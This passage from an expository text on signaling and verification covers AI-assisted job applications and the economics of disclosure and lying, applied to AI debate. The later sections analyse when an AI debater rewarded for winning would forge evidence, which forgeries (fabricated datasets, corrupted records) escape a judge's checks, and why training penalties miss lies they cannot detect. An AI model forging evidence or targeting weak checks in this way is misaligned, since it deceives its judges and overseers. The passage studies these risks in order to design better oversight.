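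To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade each proposal against the job description on nine criteria, awarding 0, 1 or 2 points for each. Five criteria concerned the particular job, such as whether the worker had understood the task, and these counted double. The other four covered general qualities such as correct English. A proposal nearly identical to another by the same worker scored zero on the five job-specific criteria. The final scale ran from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's grades matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' grades matched each other.

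Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer between opening a job description and applying wrote more tailored proposals, and this held among proposals by the same worker. Among those hired, each extra point on the tailoring scale went with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating. Among the applications employers seem to have looked at, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67. Employers paid a premium for evidence of attention to the job, but no detectable premium for general qualities.

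By the spring of 2024, the $25.67 had fallen to $14.85, a drop of 42%, and the tailoring score no longer predicted a five-star result. The scores had become more spread out, with their average rising from 5.2 to 7.5 and their standard deviation from 3.0 to 4.6, so growing similarity between proposals doesn't explain why employers stopped relying on them. Employers could still see differences, but these now depended partly on who had used AI. Among proposals written with the platform's tool, those that took longer scored lower on average. The time a worker spent still predicted good work almost as well as before, but employers couldn't observe it.

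Both kinds of damage in the worked example are plausible here. A careless worker can click once to use the tool as easily as a careful one. The proposals written with the tool averaged 11.9 out of 18, near the range once associated with the highest hiring rates. A careful worker had little room to do better, since the average job description before ChatGPT was only 93 words long.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the older market with no written signals. Workers in the top fifth for ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Able workers tend to ask for more money, so they lose out when employers can compare only prices and reputations. Reputation explained only about 3% of the variation in the ability that proposals had signalled. Employers lost almost nothing, because lower wages made up for weaker workers.

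These figures are for a complete loss of the signal, but employers in the actual market still paid something for tailoring in 2024. The figures also depend on how the model measures ability. In the model, able workers find effort easier, and the model estimates each worker's ability from the effort and price they chose. A worker who spent longer on proposals for some other reason would therefore count as able. The link between effort and five-star work supports the assumption that able workers find effort easier, but it does not show how large the effect on hiring would be.

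In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied how the arrival of the writing tool affected applications on the same platform. They used 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring by how much a letter's important words overlapped with those of the job description. Using the tool raised this measure by 1.31 standard deviations. Access to the tool helped workers who had previously written generic letters more than those who had written tailored ones, narrowing the gap between them.

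The association between tailoring and being contacted by the employer fell by 52%, and the association with being hired disappeared. The association with being contacted fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Employers could not reliably tell the two kinds of letter apart, so workers who had tailored theirs by hand lost some of the credit for it. Employers who had recently hired on the platform discounted tailoring more than those who had not.

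Employers turned to evidence that was harder to manufacture. The association between a worker's reputation score and being contacted rose by 22%. In Galdin and Silbert's estimates, a score one standard deviation better was worth about $28 in price before ChatGPT and $46 in 2024. This favours established workers, because newcomers have no record.

Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs filled or completed, or in wages. This need not conflict with the simulation, in which the hiring rate fell by only 1.5% and the main effect was on which workers got the jobs. Cui and colleagues had no direct measure of ability to detect such a change, and they followed the market for only five months after the tool's release.

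### Recruiters who read whole letters

Two sets of experiments varied access to AI directly. In the first, reported in *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues invited 137 students in the Netherlands to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. Only some could use ChatGPT. Recruiters from the companies graded the letters without knowing that some students had this access. ChatGPT raised the grades by just over 0.2 standard deviations, with larger gains for weaker applicants, but did not make recruiters more likely to offer an interview.

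The researchers' explanation is that ChatGPT improved the parts of the letter that mattered least. Recruiters cared most about motivation and clarity. Students repeatedly asked ChatGPT for help with the passage about their motivation, but that passage did not improve noticeably. Spelling and grammar errors fell by 39%, but the words became longer, and recruiters found the letters no clearer overall. This suggests that a signal can survive if it depends on something the technology cannot supply, in this case an applicant's own reasons for wanting the job. But 137 applicants are too few to rule out a modest effect on interviews. The students also used GPT-3.5, which is much weaker than current models, and a better model could ask applicants for their reasons or invent some for them.

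In a second experiment, 401 recruiters judged some of the same letters. They did no better than chance at identifying which applicants had had access to ChatGPT. When told who had access, they gave more credit to the best letters written without it, which restored some of the value of writing a good letter unaided. Recruiters would seldom have this information outside an experiment.

### When AI makes screening more accurate

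The other set of experiments also tested a theory of when AI should help an evaluator. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, model the quality of a pitch as the sum of the sender's effort, expertise, boost from AI and random noise. The evaluator knows that AI is available but not how much it has helped a particular sender. All senders choose the same effort in this model, so effort does not explain differences in quality between pitches.

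An AI boost that varies from person to person can make a pitch less informative about expertise, whereas the evaluator could simply subtract a boost that was the same for everyone. Suppose that expertise and noise each have a variance of 1. Without AI, the pitch accounts for half of the variation in expertise. Adding a boost with a variance of 2 that is unrelated to expertise reduces the share to a quarter, because the evaluator cannot separate the boost from expertise. If experts gain more than non-experts, the boost becomes evidence of expertise. With these variances, however, AI improves screening only if the correlation between boost and expertise exceeds about 0.44.

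In 2023, Cowgill and colleagues recruited 343 people with experience in only one of two fields and had them write job applications or business pitches in both, first alone and then with ChatGPT. About 800 people with hiring or investing experience estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert in the field, knowing whether ChatGPT had been used. The researchers report that ChatGPT increased screening errors by 4% to 9%. Evaluators were also willing to pay 6% to 9% more for a background check or market research.

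The evaluators rated the pitches more highly when writers had ChatGPT, but put the average chance of expertise at 45% with or without it. They had correctly allowed for the general improvement, but found it harder to tell which writers were the experts. The loss of accuracy was small and depends on how one measures it. The average squared error was 0.31 with ChatGPT and 0.30 without, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The 4% to 9% figure comes from the logarithm of that error and from how uncertain the evaluators' estimates were.

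Across all writers, ChatGPT helped non-experts slightly more than experts, with an estimated covariance between boost and expertise of −0.012. Among writers from countries where English is not the main language, experts gained more (a covariance of +0.056), and evaluators made smaller errors when these writers used ChatGPT. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that people with limited English can direct the model better in a familiar field, where they know the technical terms. The improvement was clear in the logarithm of the squared error but not in the evaluators' uncertainty, so this is only moderate evidence that AI can make a signal more informative. The results do support the theory's main prediction, that AI's effect on a signal depends on who gains most from using it.

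### Length, detail and polish in a debate

Able candidates find it easier to write a good application, so an application can help an employer identify them. Length, detail or polish can help a debate judge identify the side that is right only if that side can produce them more easily than the other.

Two copies of the same model use the same amount of computing to write a thousand fluent words, whether they claim that 66 papers support a statistical assumption or that fewer than 50 do. The same is true of headings, tables and a confident tone. This is the case of equal costs in the worked example, so penalising both debaters for every word would make the debates shorter but no more informative. Both debaters also receive the same reward for a favourable verdict, whether or not it is correct, so neither gains more from winning in the way that a hungry chick gains more from a meal.

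Using two different models doesn't solve the problem. If one writes better, the quality of a speech reflects which model wrote it. When the developer assigns sides at random, the better writer is as likely to defend the falsehood as the truth. Its advantage then acts like an AI boost unrelated to expertise, adding variation that the judge might mistake for evidence. Employers on Freelancer.com could fall back on a worker's past record, but two copies of one model share a record, and a good record is little help in judging a debater that must defend whichever side it is given.

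The exception is when false claims are harder to argue for than true ones. Suppose only 40 of the 99 papers are correct and in favour, and Alice wants to list 66. She can describe those 40 truthfully, but for the other 26 she needs summaries that make them look both correct and favourable without contradicting anything else she says. If this uses more of a limited reasoning budget, her case may be weaker than an honest one. Whether models argue better for what they believe is an empirical question. Even if lying takes more work, a model does not get tired, so the extra work discourages lying only if it reduces the model's reward in training or uses up something the model needs to win.

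Such a signal can work without placing any burden on an honest debater. Michael and colleagues' dishonest human debaters were often slower to write. If dishonest AI debaters were too, a judge could learn something from a quick reply, which would take an honest debater no extra effort. A penalty for detected lies would also place no burden on a debater who told none.

Even if falsehood is harder to argue for, a length limit can stop the true side from writing more than the false side is willing to write. Suppose winning is worth 2, and a convincing page costs the true side 0.1 and the false side 0.3. With a five-page limit, a dishonest debater can fill all the space for 1.5 and still gain from a win. The limit would have to be about seven pages before filling it cost the dishonest debater more than a win is worth. If both costs fell another tenfold, the limit would have to be about 67 pages,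 and the judge would have to read them all.

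## Hard evidence and the cost of forging it

A judge who can learn nothing from the length or polish of a speech may still learn from evidence that only one side can show. Hard evidence is evidence that a sender can show only if what it proves is true. If nobody can fake a scientific paper, 50 correct papers supporting the claim are hard evidence for Alice.

Unlike hard evidence, a costly signal is one that any sender could produce. It only makes Alice unwilling to mislead, so she may send a false signal if the prize for winning grows. Hard evidence holds up however large the prize is, because she is unable to fake it. On a scale of forging cost, hard evidence is at infinity, cheap talk is at zero, and most real evidence lies somewhere between.

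### Why withholding evidence can fail

A sender who cannot lie can still withhold evidence, but Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that this may not help. Suppose Alice alone reports to a foundation, which will fund her in proportion to how many supporting papers it believes exist. The true number is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60 or 80. Alice can show any paper that really supports the claim, and the foundation knows that she has read them all.

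1. If the foundation took silence as no news, it would expect 50 papers. Alice would then do better to show her papers whenever she had 60 or 80.
2. The foundation can work this out, so it takes silence to mean 20 or 40 and expects 30. Alice now does better to show her papers if she has 40.
3. That leaves only 20, so silence tells the foundation that the number is 20.

Showing only some of the papers doesn't help Alice either. If she has 80 and shows 60, the foundation assumes she has only 60. Economists call this argument unravelling, because each step removes the best remaining reason to stay silent.

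Every premise matters here, starting with the premise that Alice can't fake papers. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* attributes this premise to anti-fraud laws strong enough to stop sellers from lying. The foundation must also know that Alice has the information. If she might not have read the literature, her silence could mean ignorance, so she can hide bad news by saying nothing.

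Showing evidence must also be free. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) studies a sender who can pay a third party to certify its evidence, and whose uncertified claims are cheap talk. Suppose the sender is a seller whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the buyer pays a price equal to the quality she expects, and a certificate costs 0.1. Then only sellers with quality above 0.2 will buy one. Sellers below 0.2 have an average quality of 0.1, so the buyer pays 0.1 when there is no certificate. A seller at exactly 0.2 would also keep 0.1 after paying for a certificate, so it gains nothing by buying one.

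However, a small certification fee can leave the receiver better informed than free certification would. Whitmeyer and Zhang find this when the sender must first gather the evidence at some cost and the receiver can't watch it do so. In that case, free certification leads the sender to gather no evidence. This is relevant to debaters that have to search for evidence before they can show it.

The premise that causes the most trouble for debate is that each additional paper increases Alice's reward a little. A judge who must rule for or against her doesn't reward her gradually. Suppose the judge starts out 70% confident that at least 50 papers support the claim, and will rule for Alice unless she learns otherwise. Alice can then win by saying nothing. Even with 66 papers she has no reason to show them, so the judge can't infer from her silence that she has fewer than 50. The judge is wrong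 30% of the time, just as she would be without any evidence.

Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, analyse this problem for any finite set of actions. They prove that in every equilibrium the sender does at least as well in each state as it would by revealing everything. So Alice never loses when she is right and can prove it, but she may also win when she is wrong. Full disclosure is one of several possible equilibria.

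### An opponent with evidence of its own

Bob can close this gap. If fewer than 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, then at least 50 do not, and Bob can show them to the judge. Only the debater who is right has 50 papers to show, so the judge can rule for whoever produces them, without having to infer anything from what a debater doesn't show.

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when competition can protect a naive decision maker, one who takes evidence at face value and does not ask what the parties have left out. Competition is enough when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because any wrong decision then harms a party that has the evidence to overturn it. Otherwise it can fail, because the parties may all prefer to hide the same fact. Alice and Bob's interests are completely opposed, which is an obstacle for cheap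 talk but helps here because each debater will show whatever the other leaves out.

This protection weakens if showing evidence is expensive. *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs* finds that rivals who must pay to report typically never reveal everything, and that the decision maker may do better by barring one of them from reporting. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) explains how a second sender can do harm. Each sender expects the other's evidence to partly correct the judge's impression, so each has less to gain by paying to influence it. If showing evidence costs money, each sender shows less when the other shows more, and the judge can end up worse off with two senders than with one. If hiding or faking evidence costs money, each sender does less of that, and the second sender helps. AI makes genuine evidence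 cheaper to find and present, which should make the harmful case rarer.

### When a lie has a price

Now suppose that a sender can fake evidence at a cost. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds such a cost to Crawford and Sobel's model, in which the sender wants the receiver's action to exceed the true state θ by b. The sender claims a particular value x and incurs a cost of k(x − θ)², so doubling the size of a lie quadruples its cost. The cost might come from the work of falsifying accounts, from fines after an audit, or from a dislike of lying.

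Almost every adviser exaggerates in equilibrium, but a receiver who understands the game expects the exaggeration and subtracts it. The adviser then has to keep exaggerating, because if it told the literal truth, she would subtract from that too and choose an action that was too low.

The amount of exaggeration follows from a comparison of gains and costs. Let ρ(θ) be the claim an adviser makes in state θ. If the receiver can work out θ from the claim, making her believe in a slightly higher state benefits the adviser at a rate of 2b. The larger claim this requires costs 2k(ρ − θ) for each unit added. In equilibrium the two must balance, so

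ρ′(θ) = b / [k(ρ(θ) − θ)], starting from ρ(0) = 0.

Claims therefore exceed the truth and reach 1, the top of the scale, while θ is still below 1. Advisers with higher states cannot claim more, so they all claim 1 and the receiver cannot tell them apart. Kartik proves that some pooling of this kind occurs however high the cost of lying is.

When b = 1, the adviser resembles Alice because it always prefers a higher action within the scale. Kartik studies equilibria in which advisers with low states reveal them and the rest pool at the top. For these equilibria, his equations with b = 1 give the following results.

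| Cost of lying, k | Share of states the receiver can identify exactly |
|---|---|
| 10 | 84% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 0.75 or less | None |

When k is 2, for example, an adviser whose state is 0.18 claims 0.5, which would badly mislead a receiver who took it at face value. Every adviser with a state above 0.35 claims 1.

The receiver loses all information well before lying becomes free. If every adviser claims 1, she chooses 0.5. An adviser whose state is 0 gains 0.75 when she chooses 0.5 rather than 0, so it will also claim 1 as long as the largest possible lie costs no more than 0.75. In general, the receiver learns nothing in this model if b is at least k + ¼. Kartik proves that when the conflict of interest is large, every adviser claims the maximum as k approaches zero, and the receiver learns nothing. As k grows without limit, claims approach the truth.

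The pooling occurs because the scale has an upper end. Kartik cites his earlier work with two colleagues, in which the scale had no upper end and advisers could reveal every state at any positive cost of lying by exaggerating more and more. A debate about 99 papers has an upper end, as does any debate with a length limit.

### A yes-or-no verdict

The result is simpler and more abrupt when the judge hears only one debater and rules for or against her. Suppose this debater, Alice, is right 30% of the time. When she is right, she can show genuine evidence at no cost. When she is wrong, convincing forgeries cost her c, and a win is worth w.

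If the cost of forging, c, exceeds the value of a win, w, Alice never forges and the judge is always right. If c is below w, the judge is right 70% of the time, which is no better than ruling against Alice without listening. To do better, the judge would have to rule for Alice after seeing some items and against her after seeing others. But an Alice who was wrong would then forge the winning items, because c is less than w. In equilibrium, Alice forges in three out of seven cases where she is wrong, so a judge who sees evidence is equally likely to be right whichever way she rules. Cutting c from twice w to a tenth of w therefore destroys all the benefit of the evidence, and the entire loss occurs when c drops below w.

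A judge who can commit to a rule in advance can recover some of the benefit. If c is a tenth of w, she can announce that Alice will win just under 10% of the time with evidence and never without it. Alice would then lose more by forging evidence than she could expect to gain, and the judge would be right about 73% of the time. In general, the judge's accuracy is 70% plus 30% times c/w. A developer could impose such a rule because it controls how verdicts become rewards, but when c is small relative to w, honest debaters would lose most of the cases they should win.

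In one setting, even a tiny forging cost is enough. Barton adds what he calls weakly verified disclosure to the case of the seller with two products, where a small private preference usually ruins honest advice. The seller can present pieces of evidence, each ruling out one possible state, and fake pieces cost slightly more than genuine ones. This might describe a verification process that rarely catches lies.

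The seller is nearly indifferent between the two sales, so the small extra cost of fabrication can be enough to keep the seller honest. Barton proves that this extra cost makes a broad class of informative equilibria robust, including many that an equal dislike of all lies cannot support. The extra cost must still outweigh the seller's private preferences. Such a small cost would not deter Alice, who cares a great deal about winning.

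### Winning by having more to choose from

Few judges have time to look at 50 papers from each side. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) ask how well a judge can do when she can check only a few items and both sides have enough genuine ones to fill their quota. In their example, a politician wants to know whether minimum wage increases have historically coincided with higher or lower productivity. Of the 40 increases so far, 32 point one way and 8 the other. Two economists know all the cases and argue opposite sides. Each submits four cases, the politician checks all eight, and an economist who submits a case that doesn't support their side loses at once.

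Both economists can find four valid cases, so the politician learns nothing from seeing them do it. But the economist with 32 has more to choose from. The politician can exploit this by announcing a preference that has nothing to do with wages, say for countries with seven letters in their names. The economist with more cases is more likely to be able to satisfy it.

Under Heckett and Conitzer's random-ranking rule, the judge puts every submission either side could make into a random order and publishes the list before the debate. Whoever makes the higher-ranked submission wins. Each debater does best by choosing its highest-ranked valid submission, so neither needs to know what the other has available.

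In a simplified version each side submits one case. There are 40 valid cases in the ranking, and each is equally likely to come first. The wrong side owns 8 of them, so it wins 8/40 = 20% of the time. In general, if the right side has W valid submissions and the wrong side has L, the wrong side wins with probability

L / (W + L).

When each submission contains four cases, the outcome depends on how many sets of four each side can form. The right side can form 35,960 and the wrong side 70, so the wrong side wins only about 0.2% of the time.

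The same rule would work for the dispute over the literature. If 66 papers support Alice and 33 support Bob, the judge could ask each for four papers, read eight of the 99, and be wrong about 5% of the time. If the split were 50 to 49, she would be wrong 48% of the time, because the two sides would have almost the same number of papers to choose from.

A second rule does much better when the debaters know each other's options, as two copies of one model might. The judge randomly highlights a small fraction of the possible submissions, and a highlighted submission beats any that isn't highlighted. For every pair of highlighted submissions, she tosses a coin in advance to decide which wins, and publishes the results. In the wage example, she highlights each set of four with a probability of about 0.45%. The right side then has about 162 highlighted sets on average and the wrong side 0.3. If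 the wrong side submits a highlighted set, the right side wins as long as at least one of its own highlighted sets beats it. The judge is wrong less than 0.004% of the time.

The gap between the rules grows with the ratio of the right side's options to the wrong side's. Heckett and Conitzer prove that when debaters know each other's options, the lowest achievable error falls faster than one over any power of that ratio. Random ranking doesn't need this knowledge, but its error falls roughly in proportion to one over the ratio. They also construct a case with private options in which no rule can do fundamentally better than random ranking. If the right side has at least m options and the wrong side at most n, the error in that case is at least n/(2m).

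These results depend on the right side having more valid arguments. That is true by definition when the question is how many papers support a claim, but it is false for a claim such as "this program never crashes". One side may have a million successful runs, and the other a single input that crashes the program. A judge who ranked them at random would nearly always get the answer wrong, even though that one input disproves the claim.

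### Adding forgeries to the count

Heckett and Conitzer assume that the judge's check exposes every invalid item. Suppose instead that each side can also produce distinct forgeries that pass the check. In the wage example with one case per side and 100 possible forgeries each, the right side has 132 options and the wrong side has 108, so the wrong side now wins 108/240 = 45% of the time.

| Forgeries available to each side | Wrong side wins, one item each | Wrong side wins, four items each |
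|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 30% | 3% |
| 100 | 45% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 49% | 48% |

All the genuine cases remain, but they make up a shrinking share of what each side could submit. Asking for more items slows this decline but does not stop it.

The figures would be much worse if only the dishonest side forged. With 100 forgeries against 32 genuine cases, the wrong side would win 77% of debates with one item each, and more than 99% with four. The rule that had worked well for the judge would then favour the dishonest side, and training would reward an honest debater for learning to forge too.

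A debater can get this advantage with one forgery instead of 100, because it can use the published ranking to find the most valuable item and fake only that one. The advantage depends on how many forgeries the debater could make, and a cost per forgery does little to limit that number once the debater can meet the cost of one. The judge does better if the kind of evidence limits the options. For example, the number of countries and decades is limited, and a reliable record of which countries raised the minimum wage in which decades would leave no room for another hundred cases.

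### What AI can forge

Whether AI makes a piece of evidence easier to forge depends on how the judge checks it. A system that produces convincing text and images will make forgery easy if the judge can only check whether the evidence looks right, but fluent writing won't help a forgery get through a calculation that only valid evidence can pass.

| Evidence | What checking the item can establish | What it leaves open |
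|---|---|---|
| Document, image or recording | It looks authentic | Whether it is |
| Citation | A catalogue lists the work | Whether the work is sound and supports the claim |
| Dataset with analysis code | The code produces the stated result from these numbers | Whether anyone measured them |
| Digitally signed record | Someone with the signing key approved it | Whether its contents are true |
| Program the judge can run | What it does on the inputs she tries | What it does on others |
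| Machine-checked proof | A formal statement follows from stated assumptions | Whether that statement captures the disputed claim |

Documents and images are the most vulnerable to forgery. They used to have some value as evidence because a good fake took skill and time, but AI reduces the need for both. Fabricated data are a subtler problem because a debater can generate numbers with a realistic spread, a few missing entries and the desired correlation. When the judge reruns the analysis, she will get the result the debater reported, which confirms the arithmetic but not where the numbers came from.

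An invented citation is easy to write, but a judge can usually expose it easily by looking it up in a catalogue. This works as long as the catalogue is independent of the debaters and nobody has filled it with fake entries. Software that marks verbatim quotations works the same way, by comparing each quotation with a source that the debater did not write.

A machine-checked proof needs no outside source. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the checker has no bugs, only a valid proof will pass, so the statement a debater proves this way is a theorem. Similarly, if a debater claims that a program crashes on a given input, the judge can run it and see. AI can make these kinds of hard evidence more plentiful, because it makes them easier to find but not easier to fake.

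Hard evidence can be genuine and still mislead. A debater might prove a formal statement that resembles the disputed claim but contains an extra assumption the debater doesn't mention. A true result can also mislead when it is reported selectively, like the surprising statistic that Li and colleagues' research agent picked out of hundreds. The opponent can then show the other results, if it has access to them.

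The dispute over 99 papers mixes several of these kinds of evidence. A machine can check whether a paper's algebra is right and whether its code produces its tables. But whether the researchers really surveyed 2,000 people is a fact about the past that no calculation on the paper can settle. The judge has to find a record of the survey that Alice and Bob did not supply.

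## Checking claims: how often a lie must be caught, and against which records

Finding an independent record of a survey takes time, and a judge with 99 papers to consider cannot do it for all of them. She may not need to, because occasional checks can keep Alice honest even about unchecked papers if Alice loses something whenever the judge exposes a lie. The number of checks needed depends on what Alice could gain by lying and lose by being caught, and the checks work only if the records are genuine.

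### When lying pays

Suppose Alice has no genuine evidence on some point. She can say nothing about it, or forge an item at cost k. If the forgery gets past the judge, Alice gains G compared with saying nothing. If the judge catches it, Alice loses L. Let d be the chance that the judge catches it. On average, forging brings Alice

(1 − d)G − dL − k,

while saying nothing brings 0. Forging therefore pays when

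d < (G − k) / (G + L).

| Gain, G | Penalty, L | Forging cost, k | Detection rate needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 9 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

When the gain and the penalty are both 1, lowering the forging cost from 0.5 to 0 raises the share of lies the judge must catch from 25% to 50%. Raising the penalty to 9 then lowers that share to 10%, so a larger penalty can more than make up for free forgery.

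Unless the judge's checks are perfect, the share of forgeries she catches is lower than the share of items she checks. If a check exposes 80% of forgeries, she has to check 62.5% of items to catch half of the forgeries. If it exposes only 40%, she catches fewer than half even if she checks every item.

Alice also chooses which lie to tell. Suppose the judge catches 60% of faked quotations and 5% of faked datasets, faking either takes no effort, and the gain from an undetected lie and the penalty for a detected one are both 1. Alice then loses 0.2 on average by faking a quotation but gains 0.9 by faking a dataset. She will fake datasets, so the average detection rate is irrelevant here. The judge has to reach the threshold for the useful lie that is hardest to detect.

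### A debater who loses by conceding

A debater whom the developer has told to defend the wrong answer loses the debate if it says nothing or concedes, and also if the judge catches it lying. Exposure leaves it no worse off than conceding, so L is 0, and if forging takes no effort, the required detection rate is 100%. A judge who catches 99% of lies would not deter this debater, because lying still gives it a 1% chance of winning and conceding gives it none.

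A larger penalty for losing doesn't change this. Even under the logarithmic score that Michael and colleagues used, which has no lower limit, a debater who concedes can expect about the same score as one the judge has caught lying.

To deter the lie, the developer has to add a penalty beyond losing the debate. If winning is worth 1 more than losing, an extra penalty of 1 lowers the required detection rate to 50%, and a penalty of 9 lowers it to 10%.

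The developer could also reward debaters for conceding. If a concession earns half as much as a win, lying has a higher expected reward than conceding only when the judge catches the lie less than half the time, even with no extra penalty for being caught. The format that Elasky and colleagues tested, where both debaters can win, offers a similar alternative to lying. But a debater who is right will also concede if it expects the judge to get the answer wrong more than half the time.

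### Why sparrows can signal cheaply

Talking takes almost no effort, yet people often believe one another even when their interests conflict. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, explained how this is possible by comparing two birds. A peahen cannot check a peacock's genes before she chooses him, or punish him if they turn out to be poor, so only the burden of growing his tail keeps the signal honest. Male sparrows advertise their fighting ability with a black bib that takes very little effort to grow. Other sparrows can test the claim by approaching or starting a fight, and they attack birds that are weaker than their bibs suggest.

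Lachmann and colleagues predict that animals and people will use cheap signals when their interests coincide or the receiver can verify the claim, and costly signals otherwise. They also expect people to use costly signals in one-off encounters and whenever the expected gain from deceiving exceeds the expected punishment (the inequality above).

Penalties imposed by listeners can also be more precise than penalties built into a signal. Lachmann and colleagues imagine a language of six words, in which a person asks a relative for one, two or three goats, rabbits or apples. If the word "two" carries a penalty large enough to stop someone who needs one goat from asking for two, the penalty is too large for the word to be used for apples. The penalty has to depend on the whole sentence, which is possible when listeners impose it. Likewise, in a debate, a penalty can fall on false claims alone,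 but only if somebody understands and checks each claim.

Punishment also deters lying for longer than the difficulty of producing a signal does, because signallers keep finding easier ways to produce signals but do not control what receivers do to liars. Easily produced text therefore need not end honest communication between people, since speaking already took little effort. But it becomes a threat if it makes lies less likely to be caught.

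Lachmann and colleagues call their account of language a sketch and leave open why listeners would bother to punish liars. A judge who decides case by case whether to check a claim has a similar problem. Suppose accepting a false claim is 20 times as bad for her as doing a check. Checking is then worthwhile only if she thinks the claim has at least a 5% chance of being false. If her checks deterred every lie, she would stop checking, and lying would become worthwhile again. In equilibrium, about 5% of the claims she hears are false. A developer can avoid this by committing in advance to check a fixed share of claims, even when recent checks have found no false ones.

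A judge may also punish honest debaters by mistake. Lachmann and colleagues point out that if sparrows often misread one another's bibs, honest birds also end up in harmful fights. Suppose the judge wrongly condemns genuine evidence with probability f. An honest debater gains by showing it only if f is below G/(G + L). With a gain G of 1 and a penalty L of 9, a 10% error rate is enough to make genuine evidence not worth showing. A heavy penalty lets the judge deter lying while catching fewer lies, but it makes her false accusations more damaging.

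Checking a random sample eases this conflict. Suppose the judge checks one item in ten, and her checks catch 80% of forgeries but also wrongly condemn 5% of genuine items. A forger then has an 8% chance of being punished, and an honest debater has a 0.5% chance. A penalty of 12 times the gain is enough to deter forgery even if forging takes no effort, and the honest debater still keeps about 94% of the gain on average.

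### Penalties in training

In training, the penalty for a lie is a lower score for the output in which a check found it. Fines deter people who anticipate them, but this penalty works whether or not the model anticipates or dislikes it. It works only if the model tells such lies during training and the checks catch some of them.

This makes rare, severe penalties less reliable than the inequality suggests, so it is safer to catch lies often than to punish them severely. If checks catch 1% of lies, a penalty of 99 would cancel out a gain of 1 on average. But if the model tries a certain kind of lie 50 times in training, the checks have about a 60% chance of catching none of them, and training would then reward every lie that won a debate. Some common algorithms also rescale each score by the spread of scores among several attempts at the same question. With eight attempts, no score can be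 more than about 2.6 standard deviations below the average, so increasing a penalty from 99 to 9,900 has hardly any effect.

A penalty also changes only the behaviour that the checks can detect. If they catch fake quotations but miss fake datasets, training will remove only the fake quotations. The number of detected lies would fall, just as it would if the model had become honest. The penalties also stop when training does, unless the developer keeps auditing the model's work and retraining it. If the debates end then too, as Irving and colleagues suggested, users depend on the model staying honest without any checks.

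### How cheaper checking can leave people less informed

Lukyanov and Safaryan (2026), in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, found conditions under which a judge does not gain when checking becomes cheaper. In their model, a sender wants an audience to accept something, such as a new product, that is probably bad. The sender can commit to a public test and to reporting its result truthfully, but a more informative test costs more. Each member of the audience sees the result and can then pay to learn the truth for certain.

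Suppose the product has a 10% chance of being good. A wrong decision costs a person 1, and people accept the product if they think it is at least 50% likely to be good. The cost of a check is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across people. For a suitable cost of testing, the sender's best test shows the product to be bad in 80% of cases and raises the chance that it is good to 50% in the other 20%. Half the audience then checks, so on average 10% of people check.

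If the highest cost of a check fell from 1 to 0.5, everyone would check after a favourable result, and half the time they would find that the product was bad. The remaining acceptances would barely cover the cost of the test, so the sender would do better not to run one. People would then keep their initial estimate of 10%, and a fifth of them would check.

| | Checks cost up to 1 | Checks cost up to 0.5 |
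|---|---|---|
| People who check | 10% | 20% |
| People who become certain the product is good | 5% | 2% |
| People who become certain it is bad | 85% | 18% |
| Wrong decisions | 5% | 8% |

People check twice as often but know far less. They spend less on checking, but the savings don't make up for the extra mistakes. The sender is worse off too.

The result holds only in part of the model. Let π be the initial chance that the product is good, and let the cost of a check be spread evenly between 0 and 1/r. The sender pays κ times the variance in beliefs that its test creates. Lukyanov and Safaryan prove the result when π is below one half, people's thresholds for accepting are close to one half, and

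2 < κ < 4(1 − π) and 4π < r < 4 − κ,

with r then rising to 2 or just below it. In the example, π is 0.1, κ is 2.5, and r rises from 1 to 2. Lukyanov and Safaryan also describe earlier models in which cheaper checking does help the audience, including one by Ludmila Matysková and Alfonso Montes in which the sender's information is free.

In this model, the audience is worse off because the sender stops supplying information that the extra checks don't replace, even though nobody lies or forges anything. Debate offers some protection, since Bob has a reason to supply what Alice leaves out. But if gathering evidence uses up a limited resource, such as a debater's reasoning budget, both debaters might leave more of the work to a judge who can check claims easily. A developer who wants to know whether better checking tools have helped should therefore measure how often the judge is right, because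 the number of checks she makes can rise while her accuracy falls.

### When the record is forged

All these calculations assume that a check compares the claim with the truth. In practice the judge compares it with a record, such as a paper, a log or a photograph. If the record is false, she can carry out the check perfectly and still get the wrong answer.

Suppose 40 of the 99 papers are correct and support the claim, 49 do not count, and the other ten are fabrications that look correct and favourable. Alice lists 50 papers, just enough to win. If reading a fabricated paper always exposes it, the judge has a 60% chance of finding at least one by opening four of the 50 at random, which is enough to deter Alice when her gain from lying equals her penalty for being caught. If a careful reading exposes a fabrication only one time in ten, reading four papers gives the judge an 8% chance, and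 the judge would have to read 34 to reach 50%. If the data look realistic and the code runs, even reading all 50 papers may expose nothing, and each one could make the judge more confident of the wrong answer.

A larger penalty doesn't help in this last case, because the chance of detection is zero. If Alice gains 1 by winning and spends 0.2 to corrupt the record, she nets 0.8 whatever the penalty. The forging cost must therefore include faking both the item and every record the judge might compare it with.

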